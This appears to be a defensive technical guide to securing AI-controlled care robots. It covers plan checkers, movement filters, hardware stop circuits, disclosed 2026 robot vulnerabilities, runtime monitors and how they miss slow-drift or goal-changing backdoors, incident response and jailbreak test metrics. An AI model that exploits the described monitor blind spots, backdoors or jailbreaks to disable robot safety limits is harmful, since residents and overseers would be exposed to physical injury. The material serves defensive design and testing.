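When the software checks a whole plan, the standard "until" requires the badge to appear eventually, so it would reject an errand unrelated to medicine. The engineer could use "weak until", which doesn't require the badge to appear if the robot never hands over medicine. The formula also permits every later handover once one nurse has been present, so the software should restart the check for each delivery. It's worth having a second engineer test each constraint on a few plans that should pass and a few that should fail.

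A language model can then add constraints for the current map, such as keeping hot drinks away from a room where someone has fallen. The model should be able to add prohibitions, but not delete the engineer's constraints or require the robot to achieve anything. That restriction would have blocked the requirement to put the carbon monoxide detector on a shelf, but it wouldn't have added the missing rule against moving the detector.

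For errands that involve medicine, a judge from a different developer could check the whole plan once before the robot sets off, when a delay of several seconds matters little. If any checker rejects the plan or fails to answer, the robot should show a nurse which step caused the problem and stay where it is unless it's blocking a doorway. The nurse can change the errand but shouldn't be able to dismiss a constraint with one tap.

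### Robots that don't write plans

These checkers need a plan, so they can't check a VLA that goes straight from images to movements. Liu and colleagues note that another component may then be able to enforce limits only on the action itself. That component could check a list of joint angles against limits on reach or speed, but it couldn't determine from the angles whether the cup in the gripper contains tea or bleach.

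Putting a planner in front of the VLA solves only part of the problem. Like AuthGuard-R's gate, RoboGuard could check the instruction "pick up the cup", but not whether the VLA picks up the pill bottle instead, or how hard it squeezes.

Liu and colleagues suggest that future VLAs should produce information for outside monitors, such as how uncertain they are, how unsafe a movement could be, and why they chose it. That would give a checker more evidence, but a VLA's stated reasons may not match its movements, so the checker shouldn't approve a movement based on those reasons alone.

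## Limit movement and secure the machine itself

A safety component can stop the arm from moving too fast without identifying what a VLA's commands are meant to do. It can do the same when a planner has a backdoor or has been tricked by a visitor, because limits of this kind don't depend on the AI having good values.

Limits on a robot's movement depend on the machine that enforces them. In 2026, researchers showed that outsiders could take over a humanoid robot, a robot dog and robot vacuums without deceiving an AI model.

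### Give the model fewer skills

Least privilege is a security principle that gives each part of a system only the permissions it needs. The care-home robot's language model needs to choose a room, an object and a recipient, but not how hard the gripper squeezes.

| Skill | What the language model may choose | What other software fixes |
|---|---|---|
| Go to a room | A room on an approved list | Top speed, and distance from people |
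| Pick up an object | An object on an approved list | Grip force, and a maximum weight of 2 kg |
| Hand it over | A recipient within the current errand | Arm speed, and when to let go |

Removing a dangerous skill is safer than telling the model not to use it. The Unitree Go2's language model could turn off obstacle avoidance, so anyone who jailbroke it could too. If only a technician with a cable can change that setting, jailbreaking the model won't change it.

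The robot can also lose permissions between steps. Suppose a delivery takes six minutes and uses the arm for 40 seconds. If a simple circuit powers the arm only when the wheels are still and the robot is at a pick-up or handover point, the arm is off for almost 90% of the delivery. The language model shouldn't control that circuit, because an attacker who controls the model could then switch the arm on at any time.

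### Speed, force and forbidden zones

A force limit has to leave the robot strong enough to work. Lifting 2 kg takes about 20 newtons, so an arm that can lift that much can also push someone with 20 newtons. The designer can reduce the danger by allowing the full force only for lifting and setting a much lower limit for sideways and forward movements.

Forbidden zones drawn on the robot's map are easy to set up but only as reliable as the map. If an intruder shifts the map by three metres, the forbidden area at the top of the stairs shifts too. A strip on the floor, detected by a separate sensor, would still mark the right place. A gate across the stairs would be even better if residents can use it.

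Fixed limits also have a more basic weakness. Ma and colleagues make the general point that the same action can be safe in one physical state and dangerous in another. One metre per second is reasonable in an empty corridor but much too fast beside someone with a walking frame. If the home chose a single limit low enough for the worst case, the robot would move very slowly everywhere. It makes more sense for the limit to depend on how close people are.

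### Control barrier functions

A control barrier function is a formula for the safety margin, together with a rule that keeps the margin from shrinking too fast. Let d be the distance to the nearest person and d_min the smallest distance the home will accept. The margin is

h = d − d_min

The robot is safe as long as h is zero or more. The rule is

dh/dt ≥ −a × h

Here dh/dt is the rate at which the margin changes, and a is a positive number that sets how cautious the robot is. A large margin may shrink quickly, a small one only slowly, and a margin of zero not at all. If the robot drives straight towards someone who is standing still, the margin shrinks at the robot's speed, v, so the rule becomes a speed limit:

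v ≤ a(d − d_min)

With a = 1 per second, d = 1.5 m and d_min = 0.5 m, the limit is 1 × (1.5 − 0.5) = 1.0 m/s. The table continues the example with the robot's fixed top speed still at 1 m/s.

| Distance to the person | Limit from the formula | Speed allowed |
|---|---|---|
| 3.0 m | 2.5 m/s | 1.0 m/s |
| 1.5 m | 1.0 m/s | 1.0 m/s |
| 1.0 m | 0.5 m/s | 0.5 m/s |
| 0.7 m | 0.2 m/s | 0.2 m/s |
| 0.5 m | 0 | 0 |

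If the robot always drives at the limit, its margin falls from 1 metre to 37 centimetres after one second and 5 centimetres after three, but in theory it never reaches zero.

The rule runs as a filter between the AI and the motors, and it changes each command only as much as the rule requires. At a distance of 1 metre, for example, the filter leaves a command for 0.3 m/s alone but reduces a command for 0.8 m/s to 0.5 m/s. The filter doesn't need a readable plan, so it is suitable for a VLA.

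The guarantee rests on several assumptions that can fail in a corridor:

- **The person may be moving.** If she walks towards the robot at speed u, the limit becomes a(d − d_min) − u. At 1.5 metres and a walking speed of 0.8 m/s, the robot may do only 0.2 m/s. At 1 metre the result is −0.3 m/s, so the robot has to back away, and it can't if there is a wall behind it.
- **The brakes have to be good enough.** In the example, the robot must be able to slow down by 1 m/s every second. If a wet floor allowed only a quarter of that, it would need 2 metres to stop and would hit someone 1.5 metres away. Setting a to 0.25 would fix this, but the robot would have to start slowing down 4.5 metres from anyone in its path.
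- **The distance has to be right.** If the cameras miss a resident, d is too large and the filter allows full speed. The filter should therefore use its own distance sensor instead of the language model's map.

The filter also has to let the robot do its job. A robot that keeps half a metre from everyone may be unable to hand over a pair of glasses. The home needs a separate handover mode that locks the wheels and slows the arm. The filter should enter that mode only after measuring that the wheels have stopped. If the language model's output alone could trigger the mode, the model could also get around the distance rule.

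*VLSA* (2025) reports a test of such a filter, called AEGIS, which uses control barrier functions and can be added to an existing VLA without retraining it. On SafeLIBERO, a set of simulated robot-arm tasks with obstacles, AEGIS improved the obstacle avoidance rate by 59.16% and the task success rate by 17.25%. The gain in task success is encouraging, because a safety filter could interfere with the task. Success presumably rose because an arm that hits an obstacle often fails at its task too. But the test concerned collisions with objects, and it doesn't show how the filter would perform around people who move unpredictably or against someone trying to fool its sensors.

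### What a gentle robot can still do

Even a perfect movement filter would not prevent a robot from giving a resident someone else's heart tablets, because the robot can do so while stopping at the right distance and extending its arm at a safe 0.1 m/s.

Ma and colleagues also warn that a series of safe actions can add up to an unsafe result, as when a robot pours bleach into a cup and later serves coffee in it. A filter that examines one moment at a time cannot connect the two actions. Speed limits also don't detect a failure to help, because a robot that stays still while a resident waits for her walking frame obeys all of them.

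The home therefore still needs the trolley lock and a plan checker.

### A stop circuit without software

The stop circuit should work even if an attacker controls every computer in the robot. One common design is a loop of wire that runs through the stop button and the bumper switches. Current in the loop holds a relay closed, and the relay supplies power to the motors. Pressing the button breaks the loop, which opens the relay and cuts power to the motors. A cut wire has the same effect, so damage to the circuit tends to stop the robot instead of disabling the button.

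Cutting the power can also be dangerous. If the brakes lock, staff can't push the robot away from a fire exit, so it needs a manual brake release. A raised arm may fall, and a humanoid may topple. Designers should work out what each joint does without power before they decide what the stop button disconnects.

A stop button in a phone app is convenient, but it relies on the network and the robot's software to carry the signal. Deciding when to stop is a separate matter, and some reasons for stopping require a monitor that can recognize more than contact with a bumper.

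### The 2026 disclosures

#### Unitree G1 EDU

On 27 August 2026, security researcher Olivier Laflamme disclosed two flaws in the G1 EDU, a version of Unitree's G1 humanoid. INCIBE's *CVE-2026-76640* (2026), an entry in the vulnerability records of Spain's national cybersecurity agency, covers the more alarming one. An attacker within Bluetooth range could take full control of a computer in the robot without pairing a device or knowing a password. The main cause was missing authentication in the robot's Wi-Fi set-up. INCIBE's *CVE-2026-76639* (2026) covers the other flaw, which gave someone on a nearby network the same control. Both affect firmware up to version 1.5.2.

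This computer controls the robot's movement. *Hack One Robot, Reach the Next* (Paganini, 2026) quotes Laflamme's view that an intruder could disable collision detection and other safety checks on a machine that weighs about 90 pounds (41 kg), or replace its AI models with ones that contain backdoors. An intruder who started with no access to the AI could therefore also end up rewriting its values.

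A compromised G1 could also attack others in range. Laflamme tested this with only two robots in one room, so nobody knows how well the attack would spread through a warehouse.

Unitree has fixed part of the problem. Its cloud service used to give a robot's secret key to any account holder who asked for it. The Hacker News' *Two Unitree G1 EDU Humanoid Robot Flaws Enable Root RCE* (2026) reports that Unitree added an ownership check in July. The published Bluetooth attack now requires an account tied to that particular robot or a key the attacker already has, such as one obtained before the check was added.

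The Hacker News could not verify a fixed firmware version on 28 August. According to Modern Robotics & A.I.'s *Hacked robots and AI codebreakers* (2026), Laflamme has since said that Unitree released version 1.5.5.0 on 1 September. He said it reportedly blocks the attack, but he hasn't checked the fix himself. Owners should install it and ask Unitree to confirm in writing that it covers both flaws.

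This was also the second year in a row that researchers had broken into Unitree robots through the Bluetooth channel used to set up Wi-Fi. The flaw that IEEE RAS described in four models was in the same part of the system. A buyer might reasonably ask for a way to switch that channel off once the robot is installed.

#### Ghost Robotics Vision 60

The Vision 60 is a four-legged robot that armed forces and security teams use. INCIBE's *Multiple vulnerabilities in Ghost Robotics' Vision 60* (2026), an advisory dated 27 July, describes three flaws in version 5.5.0 of the robot's control app. It reports no solution and lists no known exploitation.

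The simplest flaw is a missing login, which lets anyone connected to the robot's internal Wi-Fi watch its cameras, steer it, change its sensor settings and operate its emergency stop. A second flaw lets a modified app join a session without the real operator noticing. The third is that messages aren't protected against forgery, so an attacker on the local network can disconnect the operator and keep them from regaining control.

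The third flaw is a good reason to have a wired stop circuit, because an operator who loses the connection may also lose the remote emergency stop when they need it.

#### Shark vacuums

A researcher who uses the name tokay0 found that anyone with the credentials from one Shark vacuum could send commands to others in the same region of Amazon's cloud, because the cloud service didn't restrict each vacuum's credentials to that vacuum. Tom's Hardware's *Robot vacuum flaw lets one stolen certificate run root commands* reports that this gave access to live cameras, maps of people's homes and their Wi-Fi passwords.

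In 24 hours, the researcher tokay0 counted 1,517,605 device serial numbers in one region, and 673,816 of the devices (44%) replied to a probe. These counts are an estimate of how many vacuums the flaw might have exposed. tokay0 took control only of vacuums bought for the test.

SharkNinja, the manufacturer, told Tom's Hardware that it had "completely addressed the identified vulnerability". Modern Robotics & A.I. reports that tokay0 also lists it as patched on 20 July, more than four months after tokay0 reported it on 1 March. The fault was in the cloud, so owners had nothing to install and could not have fixed it themselves.

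### A database of robot flaws

Three disclosures are too few to show whether such flaws are typical. On 2 December 2026, the Robotic Hacking Community, a group linked to the hacker conference DEF CON, opened a database of publicly disclosed flaws in robots, drones and the AI software they use. The security company VicOne helped build the database, and the CTFtime page *robotichackingcommunity* lists VicOne's researchers as organisers of the group's Robotic Hacking Village.

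Modern Robotics & A.I. gives the results of the first analysis, which uses data up to 16 November:

| Finding | Records | Share |
|---|---|---|
| All assessed records: an attacker can use the flaw over a network or from nearby | 897 of 1,134 | 79.1% |
| Robot records: an attacker needs only a network, with no login and no action by the user | 167 of 255 | 65.5% |
| Robot records: there is confirmed evidence of a fix | 127 of 255 | 49.8% |
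| Robot records: the flaw could have serious physical effects | 81 of 255 | 31.8% |

Only eight of the 1,134 flaws required someone to touch the hardware, so a home that locks its robot in a storeroom at night protects it against very few of them. The 79.1% figure includes AI software and drones, so the 65.5% figure is more relevant to a robot. It is also more worrying, because those attacks need neither a password nor a careless user.

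Some flaws in the other half of the robot records may also have been fixed, since "confirmed evidence" is a demanding standard that the G1's September firmware, for example, might not meet. Still, the share with confirmed fixes was 90% for AI software, which suggests that robot makers are either slower to fix flaws or worse at telling customers about the fixes, and either would be a problem for a care home.

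The physical-danger figure is the weakest of the four because it is the group's own judgement of what each flaw could do. The group stresses that it doesn't represent proven attacks. The figure requires judgement because ordinary severity scores don't measure physical danger. INCIBE, for example, scores the Vision 60's missing login at 8.7 out of 10 for its effects on confidentiality, integrity and availability. The same flaw could get the same score in a machine that can't move.

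These totals don't show how many of the 81 dangerous flaws are among the 128 with no confirmed fix, which is what a buyer would most like to know. The number could be anywhere from zero to 81. The database also counts flaws rather than robots or attacks, and researchers find more flaws in machines they can afford to buy.

### Fixes for the layer beneath the AI

No single fix would have prevented all three of the 2026 cases. The table is our own assessment of what each would have done.

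| Fix | G1 EDU | Vision 60 | Shark vacuums |
|---|---|---|---|
| Authenticated commands | Would close the open Bluetooth and network routes | Would stop strangers from steering it | Little help, since the credentials were genuine |
| Separate credentials with narrow permissions | Would stop one account from getting another robot's key | Would help to keep a second app out | Would confine an attacker to one vacuum |
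| Network separation | Helps against the network flaw, not Bluetooth | Helps if its internal Wi-Fi is also closed | Can't block commands from the maker's own cloud |
| Limits that remote software can't rewrite | Would still hold with collision detection off | A wired stop would still work | Would limit movement, but not spying |

#### Authenticated commands

An authenticated command carries a code that the sender computes from the message, a secret key and a counter. The motor controller repeats the calculation and ignores the command if the codes differ. The counter goes up with every message, so an intruder can't record a "drive forward" command and replay it later.

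Authentication protects the connection between the two computers, but not the computers themselves. Someone who takes over the robot's main computer can use its key to authenticate any command. The wheels would then carry out a command to drive into someone, so the speed limit must be enforced on their side of the connection.

#### Separate credentials

If all 200 care-home robots share one key, an attacker who extracts it from a discarded robot has the key to all of them. Help Net Security's *Humanoid robot found vulnerable to Bluetooth hack, data leaks to China* reports that Alias Robotics, a robot-security company, found that every Unitree G1 used the same built-in encryption key, as did other Unitree models.

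Giving each robot its own key is necessary but not sufficient. In the Shark case, each vacuum had its own certificate, but the cloud let that certificate reach the other vacuums. DJI made a similar mistake, which it has since fixed. IAPP's *Thought for the week* describes how a man who wanted to drive his vacuum with a game controller found that his device's token also gave him data from roughly 7,000 others in more than 20 countries. The care home should therefore ask its supplier to confirm that one robot's credentials can't be used to access or control another robot.

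#### Signed updates

The manufacturer should sign updates as it signs the robot's rules, since the public key in each robot can't create a signature. Manufacturers sometimes treat encryption as proof that an update is genuine, but if every robot contains the decryption key, someone who extracts it may be able to forge a convincing update.

As of February 2026, an outsider could alter Unitree updates and the robot would still accept them, according to *CVE-2026-1442* (2026), an entry in the US National Vulnerability Database. The same kind of flaw has affected household machines. CISA, the US cybersecurity agency, warns in its advisory *ECOVACS DEEBOT Vacuum and Base Station (Update A)* that attackers could send malicious updates to several ECOVACS models because the machines used a built-in key and did not check the integrity of the code they downloaded. ECOVACS has released fixed versions.

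An attacker who can install an update can change almost everything else the home has protected, including the constitution, the plan checker and the software that reports on both. So the home shouldn't buy robots from a supplier that can't explain how they verify updates.

#### Network separation

The robot should have its own network, which visitors' phones and the office computers can't reach. The robot should connect only to the services it needs, such as the language model's provider and the update server. Inside the robot, the computer that runs the language model should be able to send only movement commands to the motor controller. Then someone who breaks into that computer can't use the connection to install new software on the motor controller.

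A separate network reduces the number of people who can try to attack the robot, but it shouldn't be the only barrier. Bluetooth connections bypass the home's Wi-Fi, and the robot may create its own wireless network, as the Vision 60 does. The home's technician should list every radio in the robot and switch off any it doesn't need.

#### Limits that remote software can't rewrite

A separate safety controller is useful only if the rest of the system can't reprogram it. GCVE (2020) records an industrial controller, made by the German company SICK, on which anyone who knew the default password could disable safety features. This removed much of the benefit of keeping the controller separate from the robot's other software.

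The care-home robot's motor controller should therefore store its top speed in memory that can be written only while a technician holds down a switch inside the case. Remote software may still ask for a lower speed:

v_max = min(v_hardware, v_software)

If the hardware limit is 1 m/s and the home sets a software limit of 0.6 m/s for the dining room, the robot drives at up to 0.6 m/s. If an intruder raises the software limit to 5 m/s, the robot still can't exceed 1 m/s. The hardware limit doesn't stop an intruder from setting the software limit to zero and freezing the robot in a doorway.

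The drawback is that mistakes in the hardware limit take a lot of work to correct. If 1 m/s turns out to be too fast, the manufacturer can lower the software limit on all 200 robots in an afternoon, but an intruder who overrides that limit could still run a robot at 1 m/s until a technician has opened its case and lowered the hardware limit.

The home can test the supplier's claim before accepting the robot. The supplier's engineer lifts the wheels off the ground, logs in to the main computer with full privileges, and commands a speed of 2 m/s. If the wheels turn faster than 1 m/s, the limit is in software that an intruder could rewrite.

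## Monitor the agent and stop it when needed

Even with a speed limit that nobody can rewrite remotely, the care-home robot could carry a bottle of pills to the wrong room. A plan checker could approve the trip before the robot sets off, and an intruder could then change the destination. Catching that change requires a runtime monitor, a component that watches the agent while it acts and can intervene. *Harnessing Embodied Agents* (2026) contrasts RoboGuard, which filters plans before the robot acts, with continuous monitoring that includes recovery when something goes wrong.

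### What a monitor can watch

| What it watches | Manipulation it can reveal | How soon | What it misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inputs | A command from a sign, or a camera that disagrees with a distance sensor | Before the next plan | A backdoor already in the model |
| The model's internal signals | Unusual calculations when a backdoor activates | Often within one decision | Commands that an intruder sends straight to the wheels |
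| Movements | Wheel commands from an intruder, a frozen arm, drift off the route | Milliseconds for a sudden change, much longer for drift | The wrong pills, smoothly delivered |
| Results, compared with the signed errand | The wrong room, object or recipient | When a step ends | Harm during the step, or an errand that was wrong when someone signed it |

Monitors that judge one movement at a time can miss slow drift. Liu and colleagues cite SilentDrift, a backdoor attack in which small errors accumulate over a long sequence of actions. Suppose the care-home robot drifts 1 centimetre sideways for every metre it travels, and its monitor allows up to 2 centimetres per metre. The monitor never raises an alarm, yet after 30 metres the robot is 30 centimetres off course. A second limit of 20 centimetres on total drift would catch the problem after 20 metres, as long as the monitor measures position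 from something an intruder can't move, such as markers on the floor.

The monitor should also know roughly how long each errand takes, so that it notices a robot that is doing nothing.

A monitor on the robot's main computer is only as secure as that computer. It's better to run the monitor on a separate computer that sends the motor controller a regular "still working" signal. If the signal stops, the robot should slow down and call staff.

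### Internal signals

A VLA often has no readable plan, but a monitor can use the model's internal activations instead. *SAFE* (2025) introduces a detector, also called SAFE, that learns from successful and failed runs to convert the output of a VLA's last internal layer into a running score for how likely the task is to fail. The detector adds less than a millisecond to each decision.

A test of SAFE on a real robot arm covered 13 tasks, each with 30 successful and 30 failed runs. The better version of SAFE scored a randomly chosen failed run higher than a randomly chosen successful one 86.8% of the time on tasks it had trained on and 64.2% of the time on new ones. Guessing would give 50%. The detector would therefore probably be much less reliable on a new household errand until someone retrained it.

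The developers set the alarm threshold with conformal prediction, which uses the scores of past successful runs to cap the false-alarm rate. With a cap of 5%, for example, at most 10 of 200 successful errands should trigger an alarm on average. The cap is guaranteed only if new runs resemble the old ones. On new tasks, SAFE's false-alarm rate exceeded the cap in three of five sets of tests.

SAFE also predicts failure, whereas a manipulated robot may competently pursue the wrong goal. *TMT* compares several failure and anomaly detectors on tasks they hadn't trained on. ReDiffuser detected every run in which a backdoor disrupted the task, but only 15.1% of those in which a backdoor gave the robot a different goal. The comparison didn't include SAFE, which might do better.

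The TMT detector, which looks specifically for backdoors, improved when its developers gave it clean runs of every task. Detection of the changed goal rose from 83.4% to 95.4%, and false alarms fell from 8.6% to 0.6%. For the backdoor that opens the gripper, the average delay fell from 5.7 decisions to 2.4. Recording clean runs of every type of errand is tedious, but these results suggest it's well worth the effort.

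### Actions and their recent history

A household that rents its model can't read the model's internal signals, but it can still check each action. *RoboSafe* (2025) describes the guardrail that Wang and colleagues later included in their comparison. Before each action, a separate model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, receives the instruction, the scene and the proposed action, and retrieves similar cases from a memory of past dangers. The model then writes short conditions as code, such as "there is metal in the microwave". If a condition is true, RoboSafe blocks the action.

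RoboSafe also checks the robot's recent actions. If a rule requires the robot to turn a stove off within two steps of turning it on, and the robot hasn't done so, RoboSafe inserts the missing step and lets the robot continue. This could help in a care home, where skipping a step may be as dangerous as taking a harmful one.

In a simulated home, three planning agents carried out an average of 84.1% of hazardous instructions without RoboSafe and 4.8% with it. Success on safe tasks also fell, from 96.2% to 89.0%. On long tasks with safety rules about timing, the agents produced a safe plan for only 36.7% of tasks with RoboSafe, up from 10% without it. The tests on a real robot arm were two demonstrations, in which RoboSafe stopped the arm from swinging a knife and from dropping a wooden cube on a figure.

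These results are hard to reconcile with those of Wang and colleagues, who found that RoboSafe blocked about three-quarters of safe tasks. The two teams used different tasks and planners. RoboSafe's developers also took its starting examples and their test tasks from separate parts of the same benchmark, which may have improved their results.

The reported delays also differ. *RoboSafe* gives 0.15 seconds for checking and carrying out an action, compared with 0.13 without the guardrail, whereas Wang and colleagues measured almost 23 seconds of checking per task. A call to a large model usually takes longer than the 0.02 seconds that the guardrail adds in *RoboSafe*, so that figure probably leaves out the time needed to write the conditions. The home should measure both false stops and delay on its own errands before it buys such a monitor.

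### Results compared with the task

Pacaud, Garcia and colleagues (2025) trained a vision-language model called Guardian to compare camera images from before and after each step with what the step was meant to achieve. Guardian caught 76% of failed steps and wrongly flagged 9% of successful ones. It caught 96% of failures in which nothing had changed and 85% of those in which the robot had handled the wrong object. It caught only 61% of failures in which the robot had moved the right object to the wrong place or left it in the wrong state.

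The home can check a delivery location more simply. A reader on the robot can scan a tag on the door, and ordinary software can compare the room number with the signed errand. Guardian would still be useful for checking the object, but it needs to receive the signed errand. If it receives the planner's version instead, it will approve the wrong bottle whenever the plan names the wrong bottle.

On a data-centre processor, Guardian takes 4.3 seconds to check a step when it writes out its reasoning first, while a version that skips the written reasoning takes 0.68 seconds. The faster version is only about two percentage points less accurate on completed steps. The robot should wait for the result of the check before taking an important step. When delivering medicine, it should check the bottle on picking it up, while still at the trolley, because a check after the handover would come too late.

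Pacaud and colleagues also connected Guardian to a real arm and let the robot replan or retry up to three times after an alarm. In 60 runs, people disturbed the task by moving objects or swapping in the wrong one. The arm succeeded in 9 of these runs without a checker and 38 with Guardian. In 60 undisturbed runs, success rose from 34 to 44. When the checker was the same underlying model without the special training, undisturbed success fell to 28, so adding a general-purpose model as a checker can make a robot worse. Nobody in these tests was trying to fool the checker, so the results are better evidence about clumsy interference than about a skilled attack.

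### Why most alarms are false

Suppose the care-home robot carries out 200 tasks a day and its monitor raises a false alarm on 1% of them. If every alarm stops the robot, staff will deal with about two false stops a day.

Now suppose one task in 10,000 is under attack, and the monitor catches 95% of attacks. The share of alarms that are real is

ac / (ac + (1 − a)f)

where a is the share of tasks under attack, c the share of attacks caught and f the false-alarm rate. That gives 0.000095 / (0.000095 + 0.009999), or about 0.94%. In 50 days the robot carries out 10,000 tasks, and staff receive about 100 false alarms and probably one real one.

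Even if the monitor caught every attack, only 1% of its alarms would still be real. Cutting the false alarm rate to 0.1% would raise that share to 8.7%. But very low rates are hard to prove. TMT raised no false alarms in 60 clean runs on a real robot arm, which is encouraging, but its true rate could still be nearly 5%.

False alarms also become more likely when a monitor checks every step. If Guardian's 9% rate applied independently to each step of a four-step errand, about 31% of good errands (1 − 0.91⁴), or 63 a day, would trigger at least one alarm. That would be too many emergency stops, though a brief second check each time might be tolerable.

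The home can make alarms more reliable by requiring a second monitor to confirm them before it takes drastic action. If the second monitor has the same error rates and makes unrelated mistakes, both will raise a false alarm on about one in 10,000 tasks, and about 47% of their joint alarms will be real. However, both will flag only 90% of attacks. The two monitors shouldn't rely on the same camera, or their mistakes will be related.

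### Slow down, ask, hold or stop

Since most alarms are false, the response to a weak one should be cheap. Ma and colleagues observe that embodied agents often press on when they are uncertain instead of slowing down, looking again or deferring the action. A graded response makes caution automatic:

| Response | Care-home example | Suitable trigger | Cost if the alarm is false |
|---|---|---|---|
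| Slow down | Drop to 0.3 m/s and look again | One unusual internal score | 70 seconds on a 30-metre corridor |
| Ask a person | Show a nurse the errand and the camera image | The object doesn't match the errand | A minute of the nurse's time |
| Hold position | Keep the wheels still and the grip steady | Two monitors agree | A late delivery, perhaps a blocked corridor |
| Stop | Cut motor power through the stop circuit | Contact with a person, or someone presses the button | A visit from staff and a restart |

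The robot shouldn't work through these responses in order when someone is in immediate danger. If its arm is swinging towards a resident's face, there is no time to ask a nurse. If the problem is less urgent and nobody answers within a minute or so, the robot should wait somewhere out of the way. The nurse's screen should show the signed errand and the monitor's evidence, but not the language model's explanation, which an attacker may have influenced.

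The monitors can also work in layers. Liu and colleagues propose running fast geometric checks throughout, while a large model audits less often and intervenes when something looks unusual. Fu and colleagues' TrustVLA similarly searches for a suspicious patch only after an abnormal score.

#### When stopping is dangerous

Stopping a robot is safe only if the robot and everyone around it will be safe afterward. A robot that is lifting someone out of bed can't simply release its motors. It needs brakes that hold without power, and a way to lower the person slowly if the main computer can no longer be trusted. Even the small care-home robot could cause a fall by pulling its arm away from a resident who was leaning on it.

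A car that stops in a motorway lane may be hit from behind, so it should usually pull over first. But pulling over takes steering, braking and a view of the road, all of which an attacker may have interfered with. The car needs a simpler backup system that can get it to the roadside without the compromised parts. A drone has a similar problem, because it falls if its motors are cut.

Designers should therefore choose a safe response for each thing the robot does. The care-home robot can stop where it is when it is carrying glasses along a corridor, but if it is in front of a fire exit, it should move aside before stopping.

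Anyone who learns what triggers an alarm may be able to keep the robot idle by setting off false alarms. Repeated alarms from the same source should therefore go to a person, who can bring the walking frame and find out what is causing the alarms.

### What to do after an alarm

A nurse can resolve most alarms by looking at the robot and the errand. The full procedure is for cases where tampering is plausible, for example because two monitors agree or a rules file has changed. Once nobody is in danger, staff should:

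1. **Preserve the logs.** Copy the records, the map, the robot's memory and the version numbers of its software before anyone restarts it. A restart may erase the evidence.
2. **Revoke access.** Cancel the current errand and the robot's credentials, and change any password that the attacker may have used. The physical stop button must keep working throughout.
3. **Restore a known good version.** This includes the models, rules, map and memory. If someone planted a false note three weeks ago, last night's backup contains it too, so the technician needs a backup from before the first suspicious entry.
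4. **Inspect other units.** Search the other robots for the same note, file or network address, and ask the manufacturer to hold back updates until it knows whether the fault came from one of them.
5. **Authorise the restart.** A manager and a technician should both sign, after the robot has completed a few harmless errands with the medicine trolley locked. The robot's own report that it has recovered isn't enough.

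Restoring the software doesn't undo what the robot has done. If it delivered medicine before the alarm, a nurse must check every recipient straight away, without waiting for the investigation.

Copying the logs before disconnecting the robot protects the evidence, but it gives an intruder who is still connected more time. If the robot is still receiving hostile commands, staff should disconnect it from the network immediately. They should leave it powered on, if that is safe, to preserve the contents of its memory.

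### The ethical black box

In 2017, Alan Winfield and Marina Jirotka proposed that robots carry an "ethical black box", the equivalent of an aircraft's flight data recorder. It would continuously record sensor data and relevant parts of the robot's internal state. The record is meant to help investigators find out how and why a robot caused an accident, and so who was responsible. In 2022, Winfield and colleagues published a draft standard for these recorders that covers sensor data, movements and control decisions.

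The Nao experiment shows why the internal state matters. A video of the aggressive assistant would show it pointing to the wrong button, which a perception error could also explain. A record of its scores would let an investigator see that someone had reversed the sign.

The care-home robot has no single score for every decision, so its recorder should store each request and its source, the function call, the monitors' results, the measured movement, and the versions of the model and rules in use. The language model's written reasons are also worth keeping, though they are weaker evidence.

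An attacker who can edit the record can hide the attack. Chepuri and Srivastava include a hash-chained log in AuthGuard-R to make tampering visible. Each entry's hash depends on the entry before it:

hₙ = H(recordₙ, hₙ₋₁)

H is the hash function and hₙ is the hash stored with entry n. If someone changes entry 50, its hash no longer matches, and neither does any later one. An attacker who controls the recorder could recalculate all the later hashes or delete the end of the log. The robot should therefore send the latest hash to a computer outside the home every few minutes. The hash reveals nothing useful about the residents, but it makes any change to earlier entries detectable.

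A black box recorder can help prevent a second accident, though not the first, if someone independent of the manufacturer can read its data.

### Recording in a care home

The same recorder could become a surveillance system in people's bedrooms. It may capture residents undressing, their private conversations and details of their illnesses. Some residents with dementia may not be able to give meaningful consent, and visitors may not know that the robot is recording. Anyone who stole the recordings would have much of what the Shark flaw exposed, along with medical information.

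Saving continuous video would be excessive, since 200 six-minute errands would produce 20 hours of it a day. The robot could instead keep only the last minute of video, constantly overwriting it, and save the minute before and the minute after each alarm. Two false alarms a day would then add four minutes of saved video.

The drawback is that there will be no video of an attack discovered weeks later. The home can keep the text log for longer, since it takes up little space and records where each command came from. But an entry such as "heart tablets, Room 4, 21:00" is also private, so the log should use codes, with the list of names stored separately. Two people should have to approve access to saved video, which the home should delete after a fixed period unless it is needed for an investigation.

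Liu and colleagues ask whether protecting privacy reduces what safety monitors can observe, and sometimes it will. If the software blurs every face, a checker can't use the video to confirm who received the pills, although a scan of the resident's wristband could confirm it. A monitor that runs on a rented server sends pictures of residents outside the home, so the home should prefer one that runs on site, even if the computer costs more.

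Residents and their families should know what the robot records and who can see the recordings. A resident who doesn't want a camera in her room should still be able to get her glasses, and the robot can hand them over at the door.

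## Test the safeguards and meet the law

Suppose the care-home robot's supplier reports that the robot refused 97 of 100 malicious requests. That figure covers only what the language model wrote. The care home also needs to know what the robot did in all 100 trials, how often it fails at legitimate tasks, and whether the testers knew anything about its safeguards.

### Follow each attempt to its physical result

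A model can refuse in words and still move the robot, or agree to something that the robot can't do, so Liu and colleagues recommend reporting the attacker's success at the planning stage separately from success in the physical world:

P-ASR = attempts that produce a plan serving the attacker's goal / N

E-ASR = attempts that end with the attacker's goal achieved / N

ASR stands for attack success rate, and N is the number of test tasks. Suppose testers try 200 times to make the robot deliver pills to the wrong resident. If 60 attempts produce a suitable plan and 12 of those end in a delivery, P-ASR is 30% and E-ASR is 6%. The home should find out what stopped the other 48 plans. If it was the trolley lock, the protection will still work after a change of language model, but a better gripper will remove the protection if the arm kept dropping the bottle.

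The definition of a successful attack can also greatly change a test's results. Nguyen, Menon and colleagues (2026), in *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks*, tested eight attacks on three small chatbots. One attack, which translated requests into less common languages, succeeded 96.0% of the time when software only searched the replies for refusal phrases, but 2.7% of the time when a language model judged whether each reply gave a specific and convincing answer. On one chatbot, 31 of 50 replies only translated the request back into English.

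A robot test can use a better measure by checking where the objects and people end up. When the benchmark lists a harmful final state for a task, Wang and colleagues compare it with the final state of their simulated home. For other tasks, GPT-4o judges the robot's actions. An assessor who receives results judged by a model should ask for a sample of the recordings and have a person mark them again.

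### The evidence to ask for

A robot that never moves has an attack success rate of zero, so the home should ask for more than attack results.

| Evidence | What the supplier should report | Care-home test |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary task success | Errands completed with the safeguards on and off | Fetching glasses, trays and walking frames |
| False refusals | Legitimate requests that the robot blocked | A nurse's signed medicine delivery |
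| Delay | Typical and slowest times, from request to movement and from alarm to standstill | Someone steps into the corridor during an errand |
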